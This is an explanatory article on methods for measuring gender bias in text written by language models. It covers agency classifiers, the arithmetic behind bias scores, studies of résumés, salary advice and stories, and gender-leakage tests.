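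Word lists also ignore context. *BERTAgent* (Nikadon, Suitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that rates the agency of short phrases, with positive scores for more agency and negative scores for less. In BERTAgent's documentation, "hard working individual" scores 0.44 and "hardly working individual" scores −0.57. "Striving to achieve my goals" scores 0.73, and "struggling to achieve my goals" scores −0.67. A list that counted "working" or "achieve" would give both phrases in each pair the same score.

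Some researchers instead use lists of verbs and score only the person who performs the action. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) uses a list of nearly 2,000 verbs labeled by the agency they imply. Someone who "searched for" a thing has high agency, and someone who "waited for" it has low agency. This method would avoid counting a referee's "I can confidently say" as a description of the applicant. But each verb has the same label in every sentence, regardless of context.

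### Building and testing the classifier

A classifier learns from labeled examples to distinguish agentic sentences from communal ones. Wan and Chang built one for the Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE), a benchmark they released in 2024 and published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025.

They split Wikipedia biographies into sentences and dropped the first two and the last from each biography, which usually give birth dates and current status. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) then rewrote each remaining sentence twice, once to sound agentic and once to sound communal. The instructions defined agentic as "achievement-oriented" and communal as "social or service-oriented".

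Two native English speakers labeled every rewritten sentence as agentic, communal or neutral. The final label was the majority vote among their two labels and the one requested in the prompt, and a third person settled the few cases without a majority. Removing meaningless and ambiguous sentences left 3,724, of which 1,914 were agentic and 1,810 communal.

Writing both versions of each sentence helps keep the classifier from learning to treat "he" as a sign of agency, because "he" should be about equally common under both labels. If the team had collected agentic and communal sentences directly from Wikipedia, more of the agentic ones might have been about men.

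The team trained BERT, a small language model suited to analyzing text, on 2,979 of the sentences and kept 373 for the final test.

| Method | Accuracy on the test sentences |
|---|---|
| Matching agentic and communal words | 46.65% |
| Sentiment classifier | 52.28% |
| Labeling every sentence agentic | 53.35% |
| Classifier from the 2023 letter study | 66.49% |
| New BERT classifier | 91.69% |

The third row is calculated from the 199 agentic sentences in the test set, and it shows that the first two methods did worse than giving the same answer every time. The word matching result is not a fair test of word lists, though. Its score of 46.65% equals the share of communal sentences in the test set (174 of 373), and the other scores that Wan and Chang report for word matching are also exactly what a program would get by labeling every sentence communal. A working list should recognize at least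 a few of the agentic sentences, so the program may have defaulted to "communal" when it found no match.

The new classifier labeled 342 sentences correctly, which gives a 95% interval for its accuracy of about 89% to 94%. But this accuracy applies to sentences that ChatGPT wrote to sound agentic or communal, after people had removed the unclear ones. The human labels matched the requested versions with a kappa of 0.90, or about 95% of the time if the two labels are equally common. That figure also excludes the ambiguous sentences.

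Ordinary letters are harder to classify. The earlier classifier scored about 90% on the test sentences that Wan and colleagues made for it, but only 66.49% on the new test sentences. The new classifier could also lose accuracy on unfamiliar text.

### From sentence labels to a bias score

One of LABE's examples is a review that ChatGPT wrote of an accounting professor named Carmen. The classifier labeled four of its nine sentences agentic (44.4%) and five communal (55.6%). LABE subtracts the second percentage from the first to get an agentic-communal gap, which for Carmen is −11.1. Because every sentence gets one of two labels, the gap depends only on the agentic share:

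agentic-communal gap = % agentic − % communal = 2 × (% agentic) − 100

If men's and women's gaps differ by 10 points, their shares of agentic sentences differ by only 5 percentage points.

LABE then averages the gap for each group and reports the variance between the groups as its bias score. In an invented example, 58% of the sentences in men's letters and 53% of those in women's are agentic, and the rest are communal. The gaps are 16 and 6 percentage points. Each is 5 points from their mean of 11, so the squared distances add up to 50. The sample variance divides this sum by the number of groups minus one, which gives 50, while the population variance divides it by the number of groups, which gives 25.

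Anyone converting a published score back into a difference needs to know which formula the authors used. For two groups, the sample variance is half the squared difference and the population variance is a quarter of it. Wan and Chang report a gender score of 43.56 for ChatGPT's reference letters and, in a separate table, a difference of 9.33 between men's and women's gaps. Half of 9.33² is 43.5 and a quarter is 21.8, so they used the sample variance. The conversion is

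difference in gaps = √(2 × 43.56) = 9.33

and half of that is 4.7 percentage points. In a letter of 15 sentences, this is about 0.7 of a sentence.

Squaring also makes contrasts between models look larger. For professor reviews, Llama 3's gender score is about three times ChatGPT's (68.31 versus 22.25), but the difference between men and women in its reviews is less than twice as large. Scores from small samples are also unreliable. Mistral's reviews had a gender score of 36.61 on the full set of prompts and 0.05 on a random sample of 96.

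### Results for ChatGPT, Mistral and Llama 3

LABE has 5,400 prompts: 2,400 for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for student reviews of professors. Each prompt includes a person's name, race and gender. Biography and letter prompts also include an age and occupation, and review prompts include a department. The prompts contain no other facts about the person.

Wan and Chang tested the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 from December 2023, and Llama 3 8B Instruct from April 2024. All three are now old, and the Mistral and Llama models were small even when they were released. The table shows the percentage of sentences that were agentic in texts about men minus the percentage in texts about women. This is half the difference that Wan and Chang report. The table also includes their figures for human writing where they had any.

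| Type of text | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Professor reviews | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| Reference letters | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.7 | No data |

Every model described men more agentically than women in every type of text. This also held within each race that LABE covers (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). With three models and three types of text, there are 36 comparisons between men and women of the same race, and the men's texts were more agentic in all of them, by 1 to 11 percentage points.

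The paper's title, *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, fits the combined results for race and gender less well. Texts about Black women were the least agentic in five of the nine combinations of model and text type, and texts about Hispanic women were the least agentic in the other four. Texts about White men were the most agentic in five of the nine. White men had the most agentic texts and Black women the least agentic only in the reference letters written by ChatGPT and Llama 3.

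Wan and Chang also conclude that intersectional bias, meaning bias across combinations of race and gender, is much higher than bias by race or gender alone. Their scores are a poor basis for this, because variation across the eight combinations already includes the variation by gender and by race. With groups of equal size, the population variances add up:

variance across eight groups = variance by gender + variance by race + variance specific to the combinations

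LABE's scores can be converted to population variances by multiplying them by 1/2 for the two genders, 3/4 for the four races and 7/8 for the eight combinations. For ChatGPT's letters, the gender score of 43.56 becomes 21.8, the race score of 8.02 becomes 6.0 and the intersectional score of 32.16 becomes 28.1. Subtracting the gender and race variances from the intersectional variance leaves 0.3 for effects specific to the combinations. Across all nine cases, this remainder is between 1% and 11% of the intersectional variance.

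Black women's texts therefore score low mainly because two separate disadvantages, one for race and one for gender, add up. Black women still fare worse than White women or Black men in most of the results, but there is little sign of an extra penalty for the combination.

Few researchers have run comparable tests on newer models. Hossain and colleagues used LABE's classifier on career essays by Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024. The classifier labeled 61.0% of the sentences about men and 59.1% of those about women as agentic, a difference that chance could explain. However, the system prompt included instructions not to be biased or suggest stereotypical jobs, so this result doesn't show how the model behaves by default.

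*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examines how models such as Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 rate candidates against agentic and communal job advertisements, not how they describe people. Mao and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.0 on reference letters but counted words, so they could have missed differences that appear only in whole sentences.

### Whether models are more biased than people

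Wan and Chang say that text from models is often more gender-biased than text from people for all three types of text. They found no large public collection of reference letters written by people, so they used model-written letters from the 2023 study as a substitute. In those letters, the share of agentic sentences was 2.3 percentage points higher for men, about half the difference in the letters written for LABE.

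This compares models only with other models, but it may still be informative. The 2023 letters were based on biographies, while the LABE prompts for letters gave little more than a name, an age and an occupation. A model that is given facts may rely less on stereotypes. The two sets of letters also differ in occupations and model versions, so the biographies may not explain the difference.

The human biographies come from a dataset called Bias in Bios. LABE describes it as drawn from Wikipedia, but according to Wan and colleagues it comes from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The difference in the human biographies was 5.1 points. By this measure, ChatGPT and Llama 3 were less biased than people, and Mistral was slightly more biased.

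Even that comparison is loose, because the human biographies cover 28 occupations and LABE's cover 12, and only "comedian" and "model" are on both lists. The gender gap varies greatly by occupation. Among yoga teachers, men's biographies were 10.9 points more agentic than women's, while among dentists, women's were 2.3 points more agentic than men's. The human biographies also describe real people, who may have done different things.

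Reviews of professors provide the best support for the claim, with a difference of 0.9 points in human-written reviews and 3.3 to 5.8 points in model-written reviews. The human figure is uncertain because it comes from 447 reviews of women and 2,069 of men. In accounting, which had only 20 reviews of women, the men's reviews were 22 points more agentic, while in fine arts the women's were 10 points more agentic.

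If the agentic share varied between reviews as much as it did between the career essays, with a standard deviation of 17 points, the 95% interval for the human difference would run from −0.8 to 2.7, which excludes the differences for all three models. But student reviews are often short, and a two-sentence review can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, so their scores may vary more. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval would extend to 4.0 and include ChatGPT's difference of 3.3.

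A better comparison would give people and a model the same facts, and Hossain and colleagues came close to doing so. They had 40 students write career essays without AI, based on the same four biographies that the model received. Half the students had a version about a man and half had one about a woman. The agentic share was 75.0% in essays about men and 63.2% in essays about women, a difference of nearly 12 points (95% interval 1 to 23), compared with 1.9 points for Llama 3.3.

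This result points in the opposite direction from LABE, but the sample was small. A rough interval for the students' difference minus the model's is −1 to 21 points, so the students' larger difference could be due to chance. Also, only the model was instructed to avoid bias. Neither study shows whether people or models are more biased when they write under the same conditions.

### How the classifier's errors affect these results

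A classifier that makes mistakes can hide a difference between men and women. If its error rates are the same for sentences about men and about women, then

measured difference = true difference × (1 − error rate on agentic sentences − error rate on communal sentences)

The new classifier mislabels about 8.3% of sentences. If it is wrong equally often on agentic and communal sentences, it measures 83% of the true difference. Under the same assumption, the 2023 classifier, which mislabels 33.5% of the new test sentences, would measure only 33%. Because such errors shrink the measured difference, low accuracy is not a reason to dismiss the difference in the 2023 letters, unless the errors depended on gender.

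The new classifier learned from sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote, and LABE then uses it to score texts by the same version of GPT-3.5. This is a problem mainly for comparing ChatGPT with other writers. It is not serious for comparing ChatGPT's texts about men with its texts about women, and the familiar style may even make the labels more accurate.

If the classifier were 92% accurate on ChatGPT's reviews but only 70% accurate on students' more casual reviews, it would measure about 83% of the true difference in ChatGPT's reviews and 40% of the true difference in the students'. The measured differences of 3.3 and 0.9 points would then correspond to true differences of about 3.9 and 2.3 points, so the students would be much more similar to ChatGPT than they appear.

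The classifier labeled about 79% of the sentences in human reviews as agentic, but only about 34% of the sentences in ChatGPT's reviews. The gap may mean that ChatGPT writes much warmer reviews than students do, or that the classifier treats blunt remarks about exams as agentic. People would have to label a sample of real reviews to find out.

Errors that depend on gender are more dangerous, because they can create a difference where none exists. BERT had learned from a large body of ordinary text before Wan and Chang trained it, and may have learned there to associate "she" with caring. The paired training sentences make this less likely but do not rule it out. An auditor can check by swapping the names and pronouns in finished letters and scoring them again. If the scores change, the classifier is responding to gender.

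### Sentences that fit neither label

The classifier has to label every sentence agentic or communal, including "I am writing to recommend her" and "Please contact me with any questions". The people who labeled the training sentences could also choose "neutral".

Carmen's review shows how much this can matter. In its last three sentences, the supposed student recommends her strongly, encourages others to take her class and promises that they "will not be disappointed". None of these describes Carmen as achieving or caring. With a score of 44%, the agentic share of the six sentences that do describe her could be anywhere between 17% (one of six), if the classifier labeled the last three all agentic, and 67% (four of six), if it labeled them all communal.

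Stock sentences can create a false difference between texts about men and women, but they do little harm if they are equally common in both. Suppose a letter about a man has six agentic and four communal sentences, and a letter about a woman has the same ten plus two polite closing sentences that the classifier labels communal. The agentic share is 60% for the man and 50% for the woman, although the letters describe them identically.

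A sentence can also be both agentic and communal, such as "She led a team that cared for flood victims". A classifier that gives each sentence one of two labels records only one of these qualities. The share of sentences labeled agentic falls when a letter gives a woman less credit for leadership, but it also falls when a letter gives her equal credit and adds several sentences about her kindness. These two changes may affect a reader differently.

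BERTAgent handles part of this problem by scoring agency on a continuous scale. A sentence about a car that runs on leaded gasoline scores only −0.03, even though it contains the word "lead". But BERTAgent measures something different from LABE. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), which uses BERTAgent, defines agency as the capacity to set goals, plan for them and achieve them. The opposite of agency on this scale is helplessness, as in "struggling to survive", not kindness. BERTAgent could give a high score to a sentence about someone who founded a shelter, while LABE's classifier labels the same sentence communal.

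An auditor could avoid the forced choice by scoring agentic and communal content separately, so that a sentence can be both or neither, and by reporting the number of agentic and communal sentences per letter as well as their share. To check the scores, the auditor could have people label a few hundred sentences from the audited letters, half about men and half about women, without seeing the gender of the person described. The auditor could then compare the classifier's error rates between the two halves.

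## Applying the tests to career advice, interview answers and stories

Career advice, interview answers and stories require a model to make more choices than a reference letter does. It may have to choose a salary target, an anecdote or a character's hobby. An auditor can still compare texts from matched prompts, but the measure has to fit the type of text, such as dollars for salary advice, months of experience for a résumé, or word counts for a story.

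### Interview answers and invented résumés

Two studies from 2024 tested models from the same generation as the early letter studies. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Claude Sonnet model answer interview questions on behalf of job applicants. They combined popular male and female names with 60 jobs and five questions, such as "Tell me about your strength", and used a word-counting program to score the answers on 51 kinds of language.

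Answers for men were longer and contained more language about achievement, power and risk. Answers for women contained more social and emotional language and more pronouns. Applicants answer in the first person, so "she" and "he" should rarely appear and are less likely to explain the extra pronouns than in Kaplan's letters. But if the team used every combination of name, job and question, each model wrote at least 21,000 answers, enough for even very small differences to be statistically significant.

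*The Silicon Ceiling* gave GPT-3.5 only a name and asked for a résumé. Across 320 résumés, women had about 16 months less work experience than men (p = 0.022), although this did not hold for Asian names. Women's jobs were also less senior, but that gap could be chance (p = 0.071). Most of the engineering and computing jobs went to men, and most of the administrative and retail jobs went to women. Checking the résumés against a list of agentic words would miss much of this, because a shorter career shows up in the employment dates.

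### Job suggestions and adjectives from GPT-5

In *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 in August and September 2025. They invented 24 Italian graduates under 35, half of them women, and balanced the profiles by age, experience and field. Each prompt listed the person's gender, age, broad field and level of experience, and told ChatGPT to act as a career advisor and return one job title and three adjectives. The team ran each prompt three times, which produced 72 job titles and 216 adjectives.

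| Output | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in human resources | 5 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Jobs in operations, technical work and manufacturing | 3 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Jobs in product, data and research | 12 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Relational and emotional adjectives, such as "empathetic" | 27 of 108 | 11 of 108 |
| Leadership and influence adjectives, such as "ambitious" | 13 of 108 | 25 of 108 |
| Practical and reliability adjectives, such as "responsible" | 21 of 108 | 37 of 108 |

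Job titles and industries did not differ significantly by gender (p = 0.27 for titles), but adjectives did (p = 0.002). Ullasci and colleagues conclude that the bias is mainly in how ChatGPT describes people, not in the jobs it suggests. The counts don't support such a clear contrast, because the gap is 11 percentage points for jobs in human resources and 15 for relational adjectives. The difference in adjectives was significant partly because there are three times as many of them.

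With 36 suggestions per gender, a test can reliably detect only very large differences in job titles. If ChatGPT suggested some type of job to 10% of the men, it would have to suggest it to about 37% of the women for a test of that one category to have an 80% chance of finding the difference.

The 216 adjectives also carry less information than their number suggests, because nine come from each profile and, as the team acknowledges, repeated answers to one profile are not independent. If all 216 were independent, the 95% interval for the 15-point gap would run from 5 to 25 points. If they carried only as much information as 72 independent adjectives, it would run from −2 to 32. The sample can therefore suggest that GPT-5 describes women as more empathetic, but not how much more.

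The result also fits only part of the stereotype. The words for reliability, which resemble grindstone words, were more common for men, as in Alpaca's letters.

In a companion experiment, the team gave ChatGPT 114 job advertisements from LinkedIn in Italy and asked for the ideal candidate's gender, three adjectives describing the candidate, and a portrait. ChatGPT made 81 of the candidates male and 33 female. Every candidate for human resources was a woman, and every candidate for operations, technical work and manufacturing was a man. ChatGPT more often described women as "communicative" or "empathetic" and men as "reliable" or "decisive". In the portraits, 26 of the 33 women smiled, compared with 22 of the 81 men.

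The requested format allowed only "Female" or "Male", so ChatGPT could not leave the gender open. Any advertisements in Italian may also have used masculine job titles, which could have influenced the choice. The adjectives are harder to interpret because the men and women were candidates for different jobs. An advertisement for a recruiter may call for empathy regardless of the applicant's gender. To isolate the effect of gender, an auditor would have to submit each advertisement twice, once specifying a woman and once a man.

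### Salary targets and negotiation priorities

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, ran a far larger test of newer models. In their main experiment, they sent 80,000 prompts about negotiating a job offer to four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They changed only the names and pronouns, keeping qualifications and occupations the same.

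All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, and the effect sizes ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. The gap for ChatGPT's agency scores in the 2023 letters was 0.27, which is within that range.

The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate. They tended to give higher priority to remote or hybrid work (odds ratio 0.43, men's odds divided by women's) and parental leave (0.44) for women, and to stock options (1.64) and help with relocation (1.59) for men. Priorities differed significantly for 24 of the 25 items, but these differences are not independent, because moving one item up a ranking pushes others down.

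An open-ended experiment with 6,000 prompts produced similar differences without a fixed list. Advice to women contained 80% of all mentions of childcare support, and advice to men contained 89% of all mentions of client engagement. The prompts included nothing about children or preferences. Born and colleagues consider the objection that women may, on average, value flexibility more than men do. As with teamwork in Kelly's letter, such an average would be a poor reason to assume that a particular woman values flexibility more.

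The career essays that Hossain and colleagues generated with Llama 3.3 70B show no such difference in the jobs recommended. In 67.5% of the essays about men and the same share of those about women, the model recommended occupations in which men hold more than 60% of the jobs. The instructions to avoid stereotypes may explain this result, as they may explain the small agency gap in these essays.

### Stories for daughters and sons

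In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for short bedtime stories, using pairs of prompts with the same narrator and country, one for a daughter and one for a son. In the 62,873 stories they kept, agentic words were 8.5% more frequent in stories for sons than in stories for daughters, words for high ability were 13.0% more frequent, and communal words were 6.7% less frequent.

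As ratios, these are 1.09, 1.13 and 0.93. The 2023 letters for Joseph and Kelly had ratios of 1.18, 1.08 and 0.91 for the same three kinds of words. The word lists differ, but the newer stories show a pattern of similar size. The difference in any one story is small, since a 150-word story for a son contains about 0.4 more agentic words than one for a daughter.

Fifteen models produced enough usable stories to compare. All of them had a higher ratio of agentic to communal words for sons, although the difference for Mistral 7B was too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, at about 49%.

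Three people then compared 50 pairs of stories without relying on word counts. Their judgements correlated well with the counts for communal language (0.67), but only weakly for agentic language (0.25) and hardly at all for ability (0.04). The 13% difference is therefore evidence of a difference in vocabulary, but not that readers see the heroes of stories for sons as more capable. The word counts also cover every character, and the gender cue refers to the listener, so a story for a daughter may have a male hero.

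### Stories that start from a trait

An auditor can also reverse the test by putting a trait in the prompt and observing which gender appears. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025) used 12 traits that psychologists had linked to masculinity, such as assertiveness, 12 linked to femininity, such as empathy, and four neutral attributes, three of which were types of ending. Each prompt asked for a simple story that a child could understand and included none, one, two or six of these attributes.

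GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 wrote 148,082 stories. The team counted names and other gendered words and calculated

gender gap = (male words − female words) ÷ (male words + female words)

The gap is 1 if all the gendered words are male, −1 if all are female, and 0 if they are equally common. Without any attribute, the gap averaged between 0.39 and 0.47 for four of the models and −0.06 for the smallest. GPT-4o's gap of 0.43 means that about 72% of the gendered words were male.

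The team measured each trait's effect against the same model's stories without attributes. For GPT-4o, a single masculine trait raised the gap by 0.10 on average, and a feminine one lowered it by 0.21. With this baseline, a trait that lowered the share of male words from 72% to 60% would count as feminine, even though the stories would still be mostly about men.

Across the five models, the shift matched the psychological stereotype 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the association is real but inconsistent. Agreement rose with size among the DeepSeek models, from 51.3% to 64.5%, and was 64.7% for GPT-4o. The measure doesn't identify which character has the trait. For example, a story about aggression may feature a girl who stands up to an aggressive boy.

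Newer models still favor male characters, at least when the characters are animals. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found masculine animals in 40.6% of stories and feminine ones in 2.2%. Most of the remaining stories used "it" or repeated the animal's name. These percentages don't measure how the models describe the characters.

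### German texts without gendered endings

The trait and agency measures need a list or a classifier chosen in advance. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) instead searched texts from eight models for any words used more for one gender. Their German prompts asked for short texts about a person identified by a name, a family relationship or an occupation.

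German nouns for people usually reveal gender. A male teacher is a *Lehrer* and a female teacher is a *Lehrerin*, so a simple comparison would mostly find feminine endings. The team therefore reduced words to their dictionary forms and removed gender-specific endings from nouns. They then scored each word *w* that occurred at least twice:

bias(*w*) = ln[P(*w* | texts about women) ÷ P(*w* | texts about men)]

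A positive score means the word is more common in texts about women. If a word makes up 0.03% of the words in texts about women and 0.06% of those in texts about men, its score is ln(0.5) = −0.69. The score also equals the word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with texts about women minus its PMI with texts about men. PMI measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict.

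The words most typical of men included "football", "goal" and "club". Those most typical of women included "boutique", "fashion industry", "painting" and "brush stroke".

To estimate how large the scores would be by chance, the team randomly split the texts about women in half and compared the halves, then did the same with the texts about men. Scores between genders were more spread out than scores within a gender, but the difference was small, and leftover gendered endings may explain part of it.

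Individual names can also distort the comparison between women and men. Gnadt and colleagues noticed that names such as Greta and Muhamed led to references to famous people. If the women's texts are divided at random, texts about Greta fall in both halves, so her words largely cancel out when the halves are compared. When the women's texts are compared with the men's, her words all count as women's words. Dividing the texts by name, so that all of Greta's fall in the same half, would give a fairer baseline.

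### Different topics and different credit

Writing about football for a man and fashion for a woman is a difference in topic. It counts as gender bias when the prompt gives no reason for either topic, but it doesn't show that a model gives a woman less credit than a man for the same achievement. An example of unequal credit would be describing the man as gifted and the woman as diligent after both had exhibited the same paintings.

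Topics can also create a gap in agency scores. Suppose 70% of the sentences in football stories are agentic and 50% in painting stories, whoever the story is about. If 60% of men's stories and 30% of women's are about football, and the rest are about painting, the average agentic share is 62% for men and 56% for women. The model describes male and female footballers identically, yet the scores differ by 6 points. An auditor can separate the two sources by adding up, over all topics,

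(difference in topic share × average agentic share) + (average topic share × difference in agentic share)

The part before the plus sign is the effect of topic, and the part after it is the difference within topics. In this example, topic accounts for all 6 points.

The studies vary in how well they isolate credit, because some prompts supply the facts and others leave the model to invent them.

| Text | Study | Models | Gender cue | Measure | Direction and size |
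|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview answers | Kong and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet | Name and pronoun | 51 kinds of language | More about achievement for men, more social language for women; size varies by category |
| Résumés | *The Silicon Ceiling* | GPT-3.5 | Name | Work experience | About 16 months less for women |
| Candidate descriptions | Ullasci and colleagues | GPT-5 | Stated gender | Relational adjectives | 25% for women, 10% for men |
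| Salary advice | Born and colleagues | Four, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Name and pronoun | Target salary | $1,594 to $15,915 higher for men |
| Career essays | Hossain and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, told to avoid bias | Name and pronoun | Agentic sentences | 1.9 points higher for men, within chance |
| Bedtime stories | Muthukumarana and colleagues | 16, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | "Daughter" or "son" | Agentic words | 8.5% more frequent for sons |
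| Children's stories | Masoudian and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and others | None; the prompt gives a trait | Gender gap | For GPT-4o, +0.10 with masculine traits, −0.21 with feminine ones |
| German descriptions | Gnadt and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-4o mini | Name, relationship or occupation | Log ratio for each word | Football for men, art and fashion for women; small overall |

The salary advice is the best evidence of unequal credit in newer models, because the qualifications are the same and the outcome is a sum of money. The GPT-5 adjectives also suggest unequal credit, but they come from a small sample and profiles with very little detail. The stories show that the older wording pattern persists, but the model invents the characters' achievements, so these are not held equal.

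The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 models on screening résumés. Only GPT-3.5 significantly favored men, and ten models favored women. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear gender gap, but both recommended higher salaries for men when Born and colleagues asked them for negotiation advice.

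## Testing whether gender can be recovered after names and pronouns are removed

A leakage test checks for any difference between texts about men and texts about women. Word lists cover only the differences that their authors thought of, and even the open-ended search by Gnadt and colleagues compared one word at a time. To run a leakage test, an auditor removes the names, pronouns and gendered words from a set of texts, then trains a classifier to predict whether each text is about a man or a woman. If the classifier does better than chance, gender is still predictable from the remaining words, which is called *gender leakage*.

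### How the test works

1. Generate equal numbers of texts about men and women from matched prompts, and record the gender in each prompt.
2. Neutralize every explicit marker. Delete names and email addresses, and use a single form for both genders in place of pronouns, titles, family words and job titles such as "waitress".
3. Split the texts into a training set and a test set, often 80% and 20%. Put all the texts about one biography into the same set.
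4. Train a classifier on the training set, then have it guess the gender for each text in the test set.
5. Find the words that influenced its guesses most.

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) gives the reasoning behind this procedure. If a model writes about men and women in the same way, the classifier learns nothing from the training texts that helps it label the test texts, so its accuracy stays near chance. The test texts must be new to the classifier, which may memorize its training texts if it can use thousands of words.

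How near to chance depends on the number of test texts, *n*. When the two genders are equally common, the accuracy of a classifier that has learned nothing varies around 50%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives the standard deviation as

√(1 ÷ (4*n*))

For 240 test texts, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so a classifier that guesses at random would usually score between 44% and 56%. This calculation assumes that the texts are independent. If many of them share a biography, an auditor can instead use a permutation test, repeatedly shuffling the gender labels within each biography, retraining and retesting the classifier each time, and counting how often its accuracy is at least as high as with the real labels.

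### Accuracy, AUC and macro F1

Accuracy is easy to misread when one gender is more common. Suppose a test set contains 700 letters for men and 300 for women. A program that labels every letter "man" is 70% accurate, and this figure is called the *majority-class baseline*. A classifier that correctly labels 530 of the men's letters and 150 of the women's is only 68% accurate, but its predictions are still related to gender, because it labels half of the women's letters "woman" and only 24% of the men's.

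Three other measures make this visible. Balanced accuracy, also called macro recall, is the average of the shares that the classifier gets right for each gender, here 76% and 50%. The F1 score for one gender is

F1 = 2 × correct guesses of that gender ÷ (all guesses of that gender + all texts about that gender)

The F1 score is 2 × 150 ÷ (320 + 300) = 0.48 for women and 2 × 530 ÷ (680 + 700) = 0.77 for men. Macro F1 is the average of the two.

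The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses the classifier's confidence as well as its final answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen man's letter gets a higher "man" score than a randomly chosen woman's. The example has 700 × 300 = 210,000 such pairs. If the man's letter scores higher in 142,800 of them, the AUC is 0.68.

| Measure | Always "man" | Classifier |
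|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 68% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 63% |
| Macro F1 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

In the 2023 ChatGPT letters, a man's letter has about a 58% chance of scoring higher on agency than a woman's, which is equivalent to an AUC of 0.58. A classifier that used only that score would guess the gender correctly about 55% of the time.

### German résumés and the word "Fachkraft"

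In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (September 2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues tested German résumés written by GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3, all small models from 2024 and 2025. They combined 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching company with 40 names, half of them men's, to produce 1,200 résumés per model. They avoided some of the problems with names described earlier by giving each man the same surname as a woman, making every applicant 40, and choosing first names that were common for people born in 1985.

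The researchers then deleted the personal details, removed feminine noun endings as Gnadt and colleagues had done, and merged pairs such as *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) into *Kauf-mann/-frau*. They also dropped common function words and reduced the other words to their dictionary forms.

Their classifier was a logistic regression:

ln(odds that the name was a man's) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

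Each *x* is the score of one word in the résumé. The score is high if the résumé uses the word often and few other résumés use it. Each *b* is a weight that the program learns, and a penalty on large weights (a method called the lasso) sets all but a handful of them to zero. In each of 30 runs, the team trained the classifier on 24 randomly chosen profiles and tested it on the other six. The table shows the average results and the words that had nonzero weights in all 30 runs.

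| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Typical of women's résumés | Typical of men's résumés |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5% | 0.900 | *Fachkraft* | *Fach-mann/-frau* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 0.915 | *Fachkraft* | *Profi* |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 0.754 | *Fachkraft* | *Sport*, *ergebnisorientiert* (goal-oriented) |

Half the résumés are men's, so chance accuracy is 50%. The smallest Qwen model reached 63.6% and the largest 68.7%. Both are higher than luck should produce on 240 test résumés. But the 30 runs all reuse the same 30 profiles, so while they show that the classifier picks the same words consistently, they can't replace a larger sample of applicants.

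*Fachkraft* means a specialist of either gender, *Fachmann* a male specialist and *Fachfrau* a female one. The neutralizing step merged the last two into *Fach-mann/-frau*. In GPT-4o mini's résumés, this merged form was more common for men than for women. A model is unlikely to call a man a *Fachfrau*, so the original word was presumably *Fachmann*. GPT-4o mini apparently tended to use the masculine word for men and the neutral word for women.

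Leininger and colleagues conclude that the leakage does not come mainly from overt gender markers. That conclusion is only partly convincing for GPT-4o mini, because the classifier was probably detecting where a masculine noun used to be. Merging all three words and retraining the classifier would show how much leakage remains. This explanation fits Gemini less well, since its men's résumés featured *Profi* (a professional), which has no masculine ending.

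The team also counted agentic and communal words, using German lists from the Technical University of Munich, and found no consistent difference between men's and women's résumés across the models. An auditor relying on these lists could have concluded that the résumés described men and women in the same way, although a simple classifier could identify the gender in more than four out of five résumés from GPT-4o mini and Gemini. Qwen's use of *ergebnisorientiert* for men fits the agentic stereotype, but it is a single word.

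Nothing in the profiles justifies using different words for "specialist" for men and women, so this is a bias by the standard of equal wording. But calling a woman a *Fachkraft* doesn't imply that she has less talent or initiative than a man called a *Fachmann*. The result also depends on a choice of nouns that English doesn't offer in the same form, although leakage occurs in other studies too. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that a classifier reached 81% in another experiment with model-written résumés.

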